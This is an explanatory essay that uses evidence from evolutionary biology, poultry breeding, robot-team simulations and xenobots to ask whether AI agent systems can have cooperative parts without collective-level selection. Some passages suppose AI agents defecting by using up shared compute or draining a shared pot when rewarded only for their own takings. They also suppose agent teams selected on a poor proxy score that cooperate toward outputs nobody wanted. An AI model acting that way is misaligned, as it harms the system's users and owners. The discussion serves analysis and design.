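# Cooperation without collective-level selection in engineered AI agent systems

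## How selection on whole organisms aligned their cells

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions such as searching files, running code and sending messages. Most current agents run on large language models, and developers often combine several so that one plans, others do pieces of the work and another checks the result. An *agent system* is a whole whose parts are AI agents that work together to produce a joint output that a user or owner wants.

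*Defection* is behaviour that gains a part reward, resources or copies of itself but harms the whole. For example, if an agent's reward depends only on its own score, it may score best by using up computing time that the other agents need.

Animal bodies show that a whole can have very little defection among its parts. Most cells of an animal do their work, stop dividing when the tissue is complete, and leave no descendants once the body dies. The usual explanation is a very long history of *collective-level selection*, in which whole groups survive or are copied at different rates depending on how they perform. Bodies whose cells worked together left more offspring.

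Engineers build agent systems, which have no long history of selection among rival systems. Their parts may therefore lack the alignment that cells have. If developers or markets begin to select among agents, that selection might supply the alignment. It might instead work as *individual-level selection*, in which each part survives or is copied according to its own performance, and so favour parts that gain at the system's expense. People might run such selection deliberately, or AI systems might evolve without anyone directing it, though the argument for this is disputed. Either way, much depends on what selection did for cells.

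### From free-living cells to parts

Every cell in an animal descends from cells that once lived and reproduced alone. Biologists call the events that turned independent units into parts of a new individual *major transitions in individuality*. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) lists the standard cases: chromosomes formed from separate genes, complex cells from merged microbes, animals and plants from single-celled ancestors, and insect colonies whose workers mostly do not breed. Transitions that joined relatives are called fraternal, and those that joined unrelated partners are called egalitarian. An agent system made of copies of one model looks more like the fraternal case, and a system that mixes models from several companies looks more like the egalitarian one, though this comparison covers only how alike the parts are.

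*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a group to become a new individual. First, its members must depend on one another, so that units which once replicated alone can now replicate only inside the group. Second, conflict within the group must be so slight that biologists can treat it as a single organism that maximises its own reproduction. Cellular slime moulds meet neither condition. These amoebae live alone for many generations and gather into a spore-releasing fruiting body only when their environment turns harsh, and mutants that exploit the others do well among them. West and colleagues judge that human societies also fail to meet either condition.

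*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023) reports that multicellular life arose more than 50 times. Most of those lineages never produced anything like an animal. West and colleagues trace much of the difference to how a group forms. A group is a clone if daughter cells stay attached after division, but it may mix several lineages if free-living cells come together. Multicellularity that cells cannot abandon has arisen only in the first kind of group.

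The reason lies in *relatedness*: how much more alike in heritable traits the members of a group are than random members of the population. Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, gives the condition under which selection favours a costly act of help:

rB − C > 0

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. A liver cell will have no descendants in the next generation. But the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes as the liver cell, so r is 1, and its sacrifice increases the number of copies of those genes whenever B exceeds C.

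West and colleagues add a stricter requirement for a group to become an organism, because a group can satisfy Hamilton's rule and still contain conflict. Conflict between helpers disappears if each helper is exactly as related to the offspring it helps to raise as it would be to its own. Both relatedness values are 1 in a clone and one half in a family whose parents mate for life. Conflict can also disappear if the group represses competition so completely that no member can gain by cheating. A larger benefit from cooperation may lead a group to cooperate a good deal, but it will not by itself make the group an organism.

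(Selection on wholes can begin only when wholes exist, a circularity that the computer scientist Richard Watson, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI*, calls the paradox of individuality; some theories answer it by having collectives organise before selection acts on them as wholes.)

### What holds cells in line

Most animals start as one fertilised egg. According to *Multicellularity in animals* (2022), this makes the cells near-identical again in every generation, whatever mutations the parent's body had collected, and it also exposes uncooperative mutants to selection. A body that grows from an uncooperative cell consists entirely of uncooperative cells, has no cooperative cells to exploit, and loses out to other bodies.

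Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) ran the best direct test, described in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, on the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, which grows as a network of threads. Nuclei travel through the threads, so they are the main cooperating units, and neighbouring colonies can fuse. They kept eight lines of an ordinary strain that fuses and eight of a mutant strain that cannot. They let each culture grow, collected its spores, spread them densely on fresh medium and repeated this 31 times. In the fusing lines, the young colonies merged into one body containing nuclei from many spores, while in the mutant lines each spore grew into a separate body.

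Spore yield fell in all eight lines that could fuse, on average to a third of the starting level, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not. Each fusing line now contained at least one type that produced fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone. When the researchers mixed one part of such a type with nine parts of the ancestor, most of these types produced more than their share of the spores, mainly by reducing the ancestor's output.

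Because the two treatments used different strains, something other than fusion could have explained the result. The researchers therefore let three of the evolved types compete against a near-identical ancestor with which they could not fuse, and their advantage disappeared. Both treatments passed through single spores at every transfer, so a single-celled start was not enough to protect the fusing lines, and the lineages also had to stay apart afterwards. Even in the non-fusing lines, a few low-yield types appeared, perhaps living on enzymes that leaked from their neighbours. After 41 transfers, seven of the eight fusing lines still contained cooperative types.

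Other organisms show the same pattern. *Microbial Primer* (2024) reports that in bacteria, cooperators very consistently win when experimenters keep relatedness high, and cheats win when they keep it low. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (2023) reports that slime moulds that evolved at low relatedness often lost the ability to build fruiting bodies at all. But high relatedness alone does not produce an animal. It averages 0.98 in wild groups of one slime mould, according to *Multicellularity in animals*, and that species still spends most of its life as separate amoebae.

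A second protection is the separate germ line. In most animals, a small set of cells separates from the rest early in development, and only those cells give rise to eggs and sperm. A mutation that makes a skin cell multiply may spread within the body for years, but it cannot pass to the next generation. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) reports the hypothesis that this arrangement arose as bodies grew larger and accumulated mutations. Under this hypothesis, all the other cell lineages were most closely related to the one with the fewest new mutations, so they gained most by leaving reproduction to it.

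Policing is another mechanism. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers destroy those eggs so efficiently that a worker gains little by laying. Bodies police their cells in a similar way. Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe redundant checks on cell division and mechanisms that make a wrongly dividing cell permanently stop dividing or kill itself.

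Biologists disagree about how much policing contributed to the origin of animals. West and colleagues give it a small role, because the first multicellular groups were clones and had little to police, and because each further step of suppression tends to bring a smaller benefit. Boomsma, whose work Bourke reviews, likewise holds that conflict mattered very little when these transitions began. Bourke agrees about the first clumps of cells, which were too small to have gathered many mutations, but argues that as cell numbers grew, so did the risk from mutants, and the body needed ways to contain them. He also points out that lineages destroyed by conflict did not survive to be studied, so biologists who look at surviving species may underestimate how serious conflict was.

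*The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) uses population-genetic models to show that higher relatedness generally strengthens selection among groups for policing. But when competition and policing feed back on each other, groups with lower relatedness can end up with more policing because they have more competition to suppress, so policing can partly substitute for relatedness.

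Cancer develops when these protections fail. Aktipis and colleagues describe five kinds of cooperation that a body needs from its cells: limiting their division, dying when signalled to, dividing labour, sharing resources fairly and maintaining their surroundings. In cancer, all five break down. Researchers in the field call this cheating, which Aktipis and colleagues define as breaking shared rules in a way that helps the cell survive or reproduce. By this definition, a cell can cheat without having a strategy.

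A tumour results from individual-level selection inside a body. Cells vary through mutation, some leave more descendants than others, and the descendants inherit the traits responsible. A billion years of competition between organisms has slowed this process but not abolished it. More importantly, it has limited how long the process can run, because a cancer normally dies with its host and the next body starts from one cell. Rainey describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, where tumours pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages in their own right.

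Whales and elephants have many more cells than mice, and so many more chances for a harmful mutation, yet they get less cancer than expected from their cell numbers. This fits the view that larger animals evolved stronger controls on their cells, and it suggests that the alignment of cells depends on those controls as well as on genetic similarity.

### Splitting selection in two

*Multilevel selection* is selection that acts within groups and between groups at the same time, sometimes in opposite directions. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in life, found in the early 1970s a way to separate the two effects exactly. Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, writes the result in a form that suits groups of cooperators and defectors:

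Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) + E(W Δp)

Here, p is the share of cooperators in a group, and p̄ is the average of p across groups of equal size. W is the group's fitness, which is the average number of copies its members leave divided by the population average. Δp is the change in p within a group from one generation to the next.

Cov(W, p), the between-group term, is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more copies. E(W Δp), the within-group term, is the average change in p inside each group, with more weight on groups that leave more copies. It is negative when defectors leave more copies than the cooperators in their group.

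Price's equation follows from the definitions of its symbols and assumes nothing about how cooperation works. Gardner (2020) stresses in *Price's equation made clear* that it is therefore an identity, not a prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone who does not yet know the game needs exactly that information. This reply seems fair for the question about AI agents, since an investigator can use the equation to identify which quantities to look for, even though it cannot predict how a given system will behave.

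One of those quantities is variation. Price showed that the effect of selection on a trait equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, so selection has no effect if either is zero.

### Two groups of four

A small public goods game illustrates the split. Eight individuals form two groups of four, and each individual has one unit. Cooperators put their unit into a common pot, the group doubles the pot, and its n = 4 members split it equally. Defectors keep their unit and still get a share of the pot. With c cooperators in a group, each cooperator ends up with 2c/n and each defector with 2c/n + 1. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each individual does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

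Suppose each individual's payoff is the average number of copies it leaves, and every copy behaves exactly like its parent. Group A starts with three cooperators and group B with one.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Copies per cooperator | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| Copies per defector | 2.5 | 1.5 | |
| Copies in total | 7 | 5 | 12 |
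| Cooperators among the copies | 4.5 (64.3%) | 0.5 (10%) | 5 (41.7%) |

Cooperators fall from 50% to 41.7% of the population, a loss of 8.3 percentage points. That single figure hides two opposed effects.

Group A does better than group B. Its members leave 1.75 copies on average against 1.25, and the population average is 1.5, so W is 7/6 for A and 5/6 for B. Group A also has more cooperators. The between-group term is therefore positive:

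Cov(W, p) = ½ × [(+1/6)(+1/4) + (−1/6)(−1/4)] = 1/24, or +4.2 points

Within each group, though, defectors leave one more copy than cooperators do. The share of cooperators drops by 10.7 points in A and by 15 points in B. Weighted by W, each drop is 12.5 points, so the within-group term is −12.5. Adding this to +4.2 gives the observed −8.3.

Suppose instead that someone copies whole groups with their make-up intact, so that A leaves seven copies for every five that B leaves, and each copy of A again has three cooperators in four. Defectors still take more from the pot than cooperators do, but this no longer earns them extra copies. The within-group term is now zero, so only the between-group term of +4.2 percentage points remains, and cooperators rise to 54.2%.

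The groups could instead be sorted, with all four cooperators in one and all four defectors in the other. Each cooperator then leaves two copies and each defector one, so eight of the twelve copies, or 66.7%, are cooperators. Neither group contains any variation, so the within-group term is again zero. The between-group term grows to +16.7 because the groups differ as much as possible. A body that grows from one cell is close to this case.

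Hamilton's rule gives the same answers. A cooperator gives up one unit and gets half of it back from the pot, so the cost C is 0.5. The other three members gain half a unit each, so the benefit B is 1.5. In the mixed groups, half of a member's partners are cooperators on average, whether that member cooperates or defects, so the relatedness r among partners is zero. This makes rB − C equal to −0.5, and cooperation declines. In the uniform groups r is 1, rB − C is +1, and cooperation spreads. The break-even point is a relatedness of one third. The two methods agree because, as Gardner shows, selection among groups and help between relatives are two ways of dividing up the same total effect of selection. Biologists argued for decades over which of the two better explains altruism.

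*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) used an experiment and the Price equation to test how sorting affects cooperators that destroy themselves in helping others. When every subgroup began with a similar mix, the sum of the within-group and between-group terms was negative and the cooperators could not persist. When the researchers split the population so finely that most subgroups held a single type, the between-group term became strongly positive. The two terms balanced at an average of about 1.5 individuals per subgroup, a demanding amount of sorting.

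### When there is nothing to select

The example shows that selection can favor defection within a group only if the parts differ in ways their copies inherit (*heritable variation*) and those differences lead to unequal numbers of copies. If either condition is missing, the within-group term is zero.

Many agent systems lack heritable differences, an effect of those differences on copying, or both. If a company runs ten copies of one model with the same instructions, there may be no heritable difference to select. If it runs ten different models and keeps all ten regardless of score, their differences have no effect on copying. Neither system has a history of collective-level selection, so both lack the +4.2. They also lack the −12.5, so the absence of collective-level selection does not by itself imply selection for defection.

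AI agents can fail to cooperate even without selection among them, because selection is only one source of their behaviour and often not the main one. Rainey describes current language models as cases of "persistence without descent": developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps what the previous one acquired, although nothing has reproduced in the biological sense. Training alone can produce defection. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, strengthens whatever actions earned reward. An agent whose reward counts only its own takings can learn to drain a shared pot within one training run, without any copying. An agent may also fail the collective because it misunderstood its instructions or lacks the skill. It gains nothing by such a failure, so it is not defecting.

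Engineers often set agents' incentives by hand. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) judge that collectives built this way tend to be brittle and cope poorly with new situations. They point to work in which a higher-level process adjusts the incentives of the learners below it, much as bodies regulate their cells. This is a reason to want some pressure on the collective as a whole, but it isn't evidence that agents turn against the system without it.

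*Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* (2023) argues that early multicellular groups could adapt as groups only if they reproduced and passed on differences that affected their success. Clonal groups meet the inheritance requirement as soon as they form. A team of agents may not meet it at all if its owner reshuffles the team after every task, and selecting the best team would then do little to improve the next one.

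### Aligned with what?

"Alignment" can mean alignment of the parts with the whole, where the agents' behaviour serves the system's joint result, or alignment of the whole with its owners, where that result is what the people who run the system want. The biology is relevant only to the first meaning.

An organism has no owner in this sense. Selection on organisms favoured traits that led to more offspring, and it aligned cells only with that outcome. A rat's cells cooperate very well, for example, but the rat still harms the farmer whose grain it eats.

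Aktipis suggests in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that cells in advanced cancers may begin to cooperate again, producing growth factors for one another and perhaps dividing up the work of reproduction. If so, selection among colonies of cancer cells has aligned the cells with their colony, and better cooperation among them does more harm to the patient. An agent system could have the same fault. If people select teams of agents by a score that poorly measures what they want, the agents may cooperate fully but produce something nobody asked for, and do so more efficiently than a team with internal conflict could.

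## Breeding whole groups: caged hens and foraging robots

The controls that keep cells cooperating took a very long time to evolve. Selection among groups can work much faster when people run it, because a breeder can decide whether a whole group reproduces. Experimenters have tried this with poultry and simulated robots. They have also varied how closely related group members were, which separated relatedness from group selection, two things that always occur together in an animal's body.

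### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. Egg producers limit the damage by dimming the lights and trimming the birds' beaks, a painful procedure. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an attempt to breed hens that don't need these measures. William Muir, an animal geneticist at Purdue University, began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. He housed each sire family (the daughters of one cock) together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how its members did as a group. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*.

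The selected line changed quickly:

| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The last row counts every hen that entered a cage, including those that died. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since the days survived doubled while the daily laying rate rose by about 30%. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

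Muir also kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds, but he housed these hens one to a cage, where no other bird could hurt them. Their mortality in generation 6 was 9.1%, so the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone. This control does not show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year, so better conditions might explain part of the fall in mortality from 68%.

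*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison that fills that gap. The hens had untrimmed beaks and were kept in 12-bird cages under full light. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected control line. The effect of group selection is still large, though smaller than the first figures suggest.

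The same test included a third line, and 89% of its hens died. They came from a later sample of the same commercial stock, which the breeding company had kept selecting for the output of individual birds in single cages. These hens laid the most eggs of the three lines when housed alone, but the group-selected hens laid the most in the 12-bird cages.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, call this a direct comparison of individual and group selection. That is too strong, because Muir did not breed the two lines side by side under matched conditions, and the company's programme may have differed from his in other ways that mattered.

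### Why the best layer can be a bad cage mate

The geneticist Bruce Griffing worked out in the 1960s why choosing the best individuals can backfire. A hen's genes affect her own output, which he called the direct effect (D), and also the output of each of her cage mates, which he called the associative effect (S). If we leave out everything but genes, the record P of hen *i* in a cage of *n* birds is:

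Pᵢ = Dᵢ + the sum of S over her n − 1 cage mates

Her own S does not appear in her own record, because it affects only the records of the others. Her full contribution to the cage is:

Dᵢ + (n − 1)Sᵢ

Suppose that in a cage of nine, one hen inherits a tendency to drive the others from the feeder. She lays ten more eggs a year, but each of her eight cage mates lays two fewer, so the cage produces six fewer eggs overall. A breeder who selects the hens that lay the most eggs will favour her, while one who selects the most productive cages will favour families without the tendency.

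This explains what can go wrong when a breeder scores individual hens in shared cages. It does not quite explain the commercial line, whose ancestors lived in single cages and could not gain at a neighbour's expense. Griffing's theory offers a second explanation, which is that if some of the genes that raise laying also make a bird more harmful to its cagemates, selection for laying will increase the harm even though the harm itself does not help the bird lay more.

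Experiments on Japanese quail, which also fight and peck, controlled the comparison better. In one, described in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits*, researchers bred two lines for body weight at six weeks while restricting the birds' access to food. The line selected on direct effects alone gained no weight, and its deaths rose by about 0.32 per hatch. The line selected on direct and social effects together gained about 0.52 grams per hatch. Both estimates are uncertain by roughly half their size.

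In the 2013 experiment, Muir and colleagues kept the selection method the same and changed only which birds shared a cage. Each cage held 16 quail, which were either half-siblings with the same father or birds that all had different fathers. The researchers ranked individual birds by estimated genetic value for weight at 43 days, and counted any bird that died as weighing zero. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the others. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the others.

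Relatedness produced the difference in this experiment, without any selection of whole cages. A quail that has genes for aggression and lives with its relatives is likely to have aggressive cage mates. Their attacks lower its weight, so its recorded weight reflects some of the harm that its genes do to others.

Muir selected whole cages of hens, which removed the within-group term of the Price equation, and filled the cages with half-sisters, which made them differ more from one another. Because he did both, his experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Group selection does not strictly require relatives, though. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* also describes experiments in which Wade selected randomly formed groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller population size. Group selection worked in both directions, while individual selection did not.

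### Four ways to breed a robot team

Simulated robots allow a cleaner separation because a researcher can copy them exactly. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved teams of ten small wheeled robots in a physics simulation. Each robot's genome was a string of bits that set the connection strengths in a small neural network, which turned sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robots had to find tokens in a square arena and push them to a white wall.

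The researchers varied the makeup of the teams and the way genomes were selected. In a uniform team, all ten robots had the same genome. In a mixed team, they had different genomes, no more alike than those of robots drawn at random from the population. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own score, whatever team it belonged to. Under team selection, the chance depended on the team's total score.

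They tried all four combinations on three tasks. In the first, the arena held six small tokens that one robot could push alone, and each earned a point for the robot that delivered it. The second had four large tokens that took at least two robots to move, and each earned a point for all ten members of the team, including those that had not helped.

The third task combined the two kinds of token, which created a social dilemma. A large token added ten points to the team's total, and a small one added only one. But a robot could defect by leaving the large tokens to others, since it still received its point for each of them and could collect small tokens in the meantime.

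Each combination of team, selection and task ran 20 times, with 100 teams evolving for 300 generations. The researchers then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times. The team scores ranked as follows:

| Team and level of selection | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, individual | Middle | Highest | Highest; favoured large tokens |
| Uniform, team | Middle | Highest | Highest; favoured large tokens |
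| Mixed, individual | Highest | Lower | Lower; favoured small tokens |
| Mixed, team | Lowest | Lower | Lower; favoured large tokens |

On the first task, mixed teams under individual selection performed best because they tried more designs. A population of 1,000 robots contained 1,000 genomes if the teams were mixed but only 100 if they were uniform. When the researchers gave both kinds of team 100 genomes and the same number of trials per genome, the advantage disappeared. Mixed teams under team selection still came last, because selection discarded good robots in bad teams and kept bad robots in good teams.

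On the second task, the best uniform teams scored up to 70% more than the mixed ones, and equalising the number of genomes did not close the gap. One possible reason was *credit assignment*, the problem of working out each part's contribution to a joint result. The researchers removed this problem by giving five points to each of the two robots that moved a large token, instead of one point to everybody. Individual selection then did better than team selection in mixed teams, but both still scored lower than the uniform teams. Waibel and colleagues suggest that robots in mixed teams had a harder job because each had to coordinate with nine different partners, which changed every generation.

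The third task is the most relevant to defection. In mixed teams, individual selection produced robots that gathered most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. Team selection prevented this and kept the robots cooperative. Yet the two kinds of mixed team did not differ significantly in total score, apparently because team selection was poor at picking out good foragers.

A further experiment showed how much the scoring mattered. The researchers evolved mixed teams under individual selection for 300 generations, giving five points to each robot that moved a large token, and the robots came to favour large tokens. The researchers then gave one point to every team member instead. By generation 500 the robots favoured small tokens, and the team score had fallen.

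Accurate credit therefore kept defection down without any selection among teams. Sharing the team's reward equally did not, because every member got the same points for large tokens, and only the private points from small tokens gave a robot a better chance of being copied than its teammates.

In uniform teams, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task. A robot that outscored its teammates gave its genome no advantage, because they all shared that genome. Mutations happened before the genome was copied into a team, so a mutation for ignoring large tokens produced ten robots that ignored them, and they all scored low. Bodies that grow from one cell are protected in the same way, because their cells start with the same genome.

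The two levels of selection are exactly equivalent only if the chance of selection is proportional to the score. If a breeder takes only the top scorers, individual selection might favour a genome that gives a team one outstanding member and nine poor ones. Waibel and colleagues tested this by selecting the best 30% and again found no significant difference between the levels.

### Hamilton's rule with costs set in advance

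Fully uniform and fully mixed teams are the two extremes, and Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, filled in the range between them. They did so to test Hamilton's rule. Dividing the rule by the benefit b leaves a simple comparison between relatedness and the ratio of cost to benefit:

r > c/b

Biologists can rarely measure c and b in living things, even bacteria, but in the simulation the researchers set them. Groups of eight robots gathered eight food items, and an extra output in each robot's neural network determined whether it kept or shared each item it delivered. Keeping an item earned the robot c points, while sharing it earned the robot nothing and split b points equally among the other seven. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to the points it had kept plus those it had received from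 others, with no selection among teams.

The researchers set relatedness (r) by cloning. Eight copies of one robot gave an r of 1, and eight unrelated robots gave an r of 0. Seven copies of one robot plus one other gave about 0.75. Groups with three types of clone gave about 0.5 when split six, one and one, and about 0.25 when split three, three and two. The researchers combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations.

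Because the first genomes were random, the robots began by sharing about half of their items. Sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. For example, it nearly disappeared when r was 0.25 and c/b was 0.75, but spread when the two values were swapped. When r equalled c/b, average sharing stayed near one half while levels in the separate populations drifted apart, as the rule predicts when sharing brings neither gain nor loss.

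*The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule applies to every case of natural selection, which leaves room for debate about what it explains. The robot test avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers fixed the costs and benefits beforehand and the prediction could have failed. Many mutations also had large effects or interacted with one another, contrary to the rule's usual assumptions. But the value of a shared item did not depend on whether anyone else shared, so the test leaves out cases in which cooperation helps only if several parts join in, such as two robots pushing one large token.

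*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* supports the same conclusion. Researchers paired simulated foraging robots with either clones of themselves or random partners, and ran each treatment ten times for 500 generations. Robots paired with clones evolved to help at high rates. Robots with random partners helped less often than they would have by chance, so they had evolved to avoid helping.

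The general form of the rule also covers similarity that does not come from family ties, so it can apply to AI agents, which have no parents but may be exact copies of one another. The robot evidence suggests that copies can evolve to help one another even when selection acts only on individual scores.

### Evolved alone, tested together

That conclusion depends on whether agents are scored alone or alongside others. The robots in uniform teams were scored alongside their teammates. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) evolved agents that were always alone and then tested them in a crowd.

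Their agents moved around a simulated field and sensed a chemical that they could follow to its source, as ants follow a trail. During evolution, each agent was alone with five randomly placed patches of the chemical and was scored on how much it collected. Every ten generations, the researchers made 1,024 identical copies of the best agent and put them all in a field of the same size. This field started with no patches, and the copies released the chemical themselves. The researchers measured how much the copies collected on average, but this group score did not affect which agents reproduced.

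In the run the researchers describe in detail, the single agent had learned by generation 500 to go to the strongest patch and stay there. Copies of it gathered in stationary clusters, and the group score peaked. After that, the single agent behaved much as before and its score held steady, but the group score fell. By generation 1,000 the clusters had begun to drift, and the average amount collected eventually fell back to about its generation 100 level.

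Takata and colleagues suggest that the agents' neural networks kept changing at random after the solo score had stopped improving. Changes that made no difference to a lone agent could still alter how a crowd behaved, and selection did not remove the harmful ones. If so, the crowd failed without any defection, because the copies were identical and none had gained reproductive success at the expense of the others.

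The evidence for a general decline in group performance is weaker. Across ten separate runs, group scores varied widely once solo scores were high. This shows that solo performance did not determine group performance, but it does not support the researchers' stronger claim that over-optimising individuals "almost always" makes the group less effective.

Breeders also selected the commercial hens' ancestors in isolation, and the hens did badly together. But unlike the simulated agents, the hens differed genetically and attacked one another. A developer who improves a model only on tasks it does alone, and then runs many copies together, could face the problem Takata and colleagues found. Making the copies identical would not prevent it, but scoring them while they work together would address it directly.

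### What team selection costs

Selecting whole teams leaves fewer units to compare than selecting individuals, even if scoring has to happen in the group either way. A thousand robots in teams of ten produce only a hundred team scores, rather than a thousand individual scores.

Team scores are also less informative about each part. Suppose that the heritable contributions of *n* team members simply add up and that luck plays no role. The correlation between one member's contribution and the team's average is then:

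√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

For a team of ten, this is 0.32 if the members are unrelated, 0.57 if they are half-sisters and 1 if they are clones. The difference helps explain why selection on families of hens worked so quickly, while selection on mixed robot teams was slow and inefficient. Luck lowers all three figures, but it lowers the figure for clones least because every trial tests the same genome ten times.

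The robot experiment may also understate what selection on mixed teams can do. After each generation, Waibel and colleagues drew robots at random from the winning teams and combined them into new teams, so a successful mixture never passed intact to the next generation. Copying the winning teams whole would have preserved their mixtures, but they did not test this.

Selecting whole families has another drawback for animal breeders. Discarding the other families leaves fewer lineages, raises inbreeding and loses useful genes by chance. Muir and colleagues calculated from their quail data that pure group selection would give the fastest response, but that a breeder could come close to it by putting only 20% of the weight on the group. This requires a record for each animal. Breeders can easily count the eggs in a shared cage, but it is hard to tell which hen laid each one. Team selection is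 therefore most useful where individual contributions are hard to measure and the members of each team are related.

Uniform teams avoid most of these drawbacks. If a developer copies one design into every position and scores the copies while they work together, individual selection and team selection favour the same designs, as they did in the robot experiments. But each team tests only one design, so the search may settle too early on a mediocre one. Waibel and colleagues recommend using a large number of uniform teams to reduce this risk.

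They did not study tasks that reward specialisation, where mixed teams may do better. Even in those tasks, agents can take on different roles without having different genomes. At generation 100 in the experiment by Takata and colleagues, some of the 1,024 identical agents stayed in one area while others roamed across the field, much as genetically identical cells in a body do different jobs.

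## Xenobots: living collectives with no history of selection as wholes

Xenobots are small moving bodies that researchers make from the embryonic cells of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. No xenobot's cells descend from an earlier xenobot, so selection among xenobots cannot have shaped those cells to cooperate. If the cells still cooperate, a collective may not need to have been selected as a whole for its parts to work together, and the same might be true of a team of AI agents.

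### Designed on a computer, built from tissue

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues built the first xenobots (*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, 2020). A computer program started with random bodies made of small blocks, some passive like skin and some contracting like heart muscle. It simulated each body for ten seconds and replaced the bodies that travelled least with altered copies of those that travelled furthest. The researchers ran this search 100 times from different starting bodies. They then discarded designs that moved badly when the timing of the contractions changed at random, had gaps that living tissue would close, or were more than half muscle.

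To build a moving body, the researchers placed tissue from one embryo's future heart between two pieces of tissue that would become skin, and cut the result into shape with forceps and a fine hot wire. They also stopped the cells from growing cilia, the tiny beating hairs that might have moved the body without muscle.

The finished bodies moved for days or weeks without food and closed cuts in their tissue. Six bodies built to one design moved in the direction the simulation predicted. They travelled much less far when turned upside down, also as predicted. The simulation had treated the timing of each muscle cell's contractions as random, but the real muscle cells began to contract together, which helped the bodies move.

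The search selected whole bodies by a standard the researchers chose, but it copied only simulated body plans. No frog cell left more descendants because its xenobot moved well, so the search cannot have made the cells cooperative.

Later xenobots needed no designed shape. In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) described clumps of embryonic skin cells that round up into spheres and then swim with their cilia. The cells have ordinary frog genes. According to *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, one genome can produce a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings.

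### Bodies that gather new bodies

These spheres can also make more spheres, as Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) found in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*. Each contained about 3,000 cells and swam for 10 to 14 days, until it used up the energy stored in the egg and fell apart. The researchers put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose embryonic cells. The moving spheres swept some loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells grew over five days into new swimming spheres. No new bodies formed in dishes without spheres.

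The researchers then moved the offspring to fresh dishes of loose cells. In four of five trials the process stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two, because the offspring were smaller and fewer each generation. A search in simulation suggested that C-shaped parents would do better. When the researchers sculpted these bodies from living tissue, three trials averaged three generations, and one reached four.

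The C-shaped parents still produced round offspring. These were larger than the offspring of round parents, and trials with larger first offspring lasted longer, so the parents' shape had some effect on later generations. But the offspring contained none of their parents' cells, because the researchers supplied all the loose cells from embryos. *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (Science News, 2021) contrasts this with ordinary reproduction, in which parents contribute some of their own material.

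A mutation in a parent's cells therefore cannot reach the next generation, so xenobots make new xenobots without the heritable variation that collective-level selection requires. For the same reason, a cell that exploited its neighbours could not spread from one body to the next.

### Cells with shared goals

Michael Levin, a Tufts University biologist who helped create xenobots, attributes their coherence to how groups of cells solve problems. In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, Watson and Levin (2023) argue that such groups pursue anatomical goals. A goal here is a state that the group reaches by different routes when something disturbs it. Pursuing such a goal does not require thought or a nervous system.

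Their examples come from embryos that researchers have altered. In a newt, about eight cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. If researchers make the cells much larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the same width, and a single very large cell can form one by bending around itself. Tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places can still develop normal faces. Eye tissue moved to a tadpole's tail grows into an eye, connects to the spinal cord and lets the animal see.

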